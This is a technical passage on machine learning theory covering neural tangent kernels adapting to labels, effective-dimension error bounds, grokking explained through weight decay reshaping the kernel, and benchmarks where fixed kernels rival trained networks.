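Both kinds of kernel improved when they adapted to the labels. But for the two trained NTKs, Schwab and colleagues report the best test accuracy over a grid of settings, which makes these results too favourable.

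Because the labels shape an after-training kernel, error bounds for fixed kernels don't apply to it directly. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, prove a bound for networks trained with a weight penalty. It uses an effective dimension D, which for a linear model is

D = Σ_i (λ_i/(λ_i + ρ))²,

roughly the number of patterns that ridge regression fits. For a network, Kharel and colleagues compute D from the gradients at the trained weights and correct for the curvature of the network. The gap between the training error and the error on fresh labels is then of order √(D/n). The bound requires the fitted predictions to vary regularly with the labels, and it covers new labels only at the same inputs, not predictions at new ones.

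### Delayed generalisation

Some networks fit all their training labels early but predict new data well only thousands of steps later, a delay called grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* attributes this delay to the network leaving the linear regime late. In this account, the network first fits the labels with its starting kernel and only later learns useful features.

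Radhakrishnan and colleagues built an example from 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour revealed the class. A network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, while its test accuracy was about 80%. With further training, its first layer came to depend on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. Updating the matrix M also raised the test accuracy of the kernel that uses it, from 55.8% to 100%. That kernel fitted every training image at each iteration, so the improvement must have come from the change in the kernel.

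After a network has fitted the labels, something has to keep its kernel moving. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, show that weight decay can do this. Weight decay adds the penalty (ρ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, Jθ = qf, so gradient flow gives

dr/dt = −(K + qρI)r − qρy.

With a fixed kernel, training would stop at the ridge-regression fit with penalty qρ, which leaves some error on the training labels. The classifications can all be correct at that point, but in the network the remaining error continues to change the kernel.

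The exactly solvable model with one input shows how. With weight decay, its kernel follows

dK/dt = −(4/m)fr − 2ρK.

The second term shrinks the kernel. The first term counteracts this when the prediction has the same sign as the label but falls short of it. With 100 hidden units, a label of 1 and ρ = 0.001, the model fits the label almost immediately, while the kernel is still close to its starting value of 2. The kernel then halves by a training time of about 350 and eventually settles at 0.198. Weight decay moves the kernel far from its starting value, long after the training error has become small.

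With many patterns, the kernel can grow along those that the labels contain and shrink along the rest. Pracher and colleagues derive a similar equation for one such pattern, assuming that the remaining error strengthens the kernel along it at a constant rate. The equation predicts that the delay in steps is proportional to 1/(ηρ), so doubling either the step size or the weight decay halves the delay. In their tests on addition modulo a prime, the measured delays followed this prediction across an 84-by-90 grid of step sizes and weight decays. A small transformer showed the same scaling, although the identity Jθ = qf doesn't hold for it.

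The scaling alone doesn't prove that features changed, because a fixed kernel can produce it too. In a linear model, random starting weights can add noise to predictions on new data, and minimizing the training loss never removes it. Weight decay does, over about 1/(ηρ) steps. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Xu and others that ridge regression trained by gradient descent can show grokking. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the kernel. In Pracher and colleagues' fully connected network, the NTK continued to develop patterns specific to modular addition after training accuracy had levelled off.

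### Where fixed kernels do as well or better

On the 121 tabular data sets, the fixed NTK was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the networks, and the fixed Laplace kernel was 4.4 points more accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that learning M helped mainly on the larger data sets. This fits the hidden-direction example, where 100 data points in 100 dimensions gave a poor estimate of β. With so little data, a network may adapt its features to noise.

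Fixed kernels can also compete on larger data sets if their design suits the inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy without the usual data augmentation. Adlam and colleagues compare this with 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.39% for a more recent convolutional network. They also used a kernel to predict how mutations affect a viral protein used in gene therapy, with 82,000 to 284,000 examples. It beat the best published result on three of the six data splits and fell short on the other three. On a data set of about 400,000 molecules, a graph-network kernel had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two comparable finite networks and 0.301 for the best specialised method.

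In theory, too, the advantage of networks depends on the data. Karchmer and Malach prove that if some network can learn a class of functions by mini-batch gradient descent whatever the input distribution, then a linear combination of random features can approximate most functions in the class. The number of features needed is at most a polynomial in the number of training steps and weights, divided by the precision of the gradients. This number may be impractically large, and the features have to suit the class, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary random features can replace training.

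Parity functions, which label an input by whether an even or odd number of certain bits are 1, illustrate the point. Random features can't approximate most parity functions efficiently, so by the theorem gradient descent can't efficiently learn them for every input distribution. Learning is much easier when each bit is more likely to be 1 than 0, because each relevant bit is then correlated with the label. This correlation gives the first gradient step a signal that is missing when the bits are fair coin flips.
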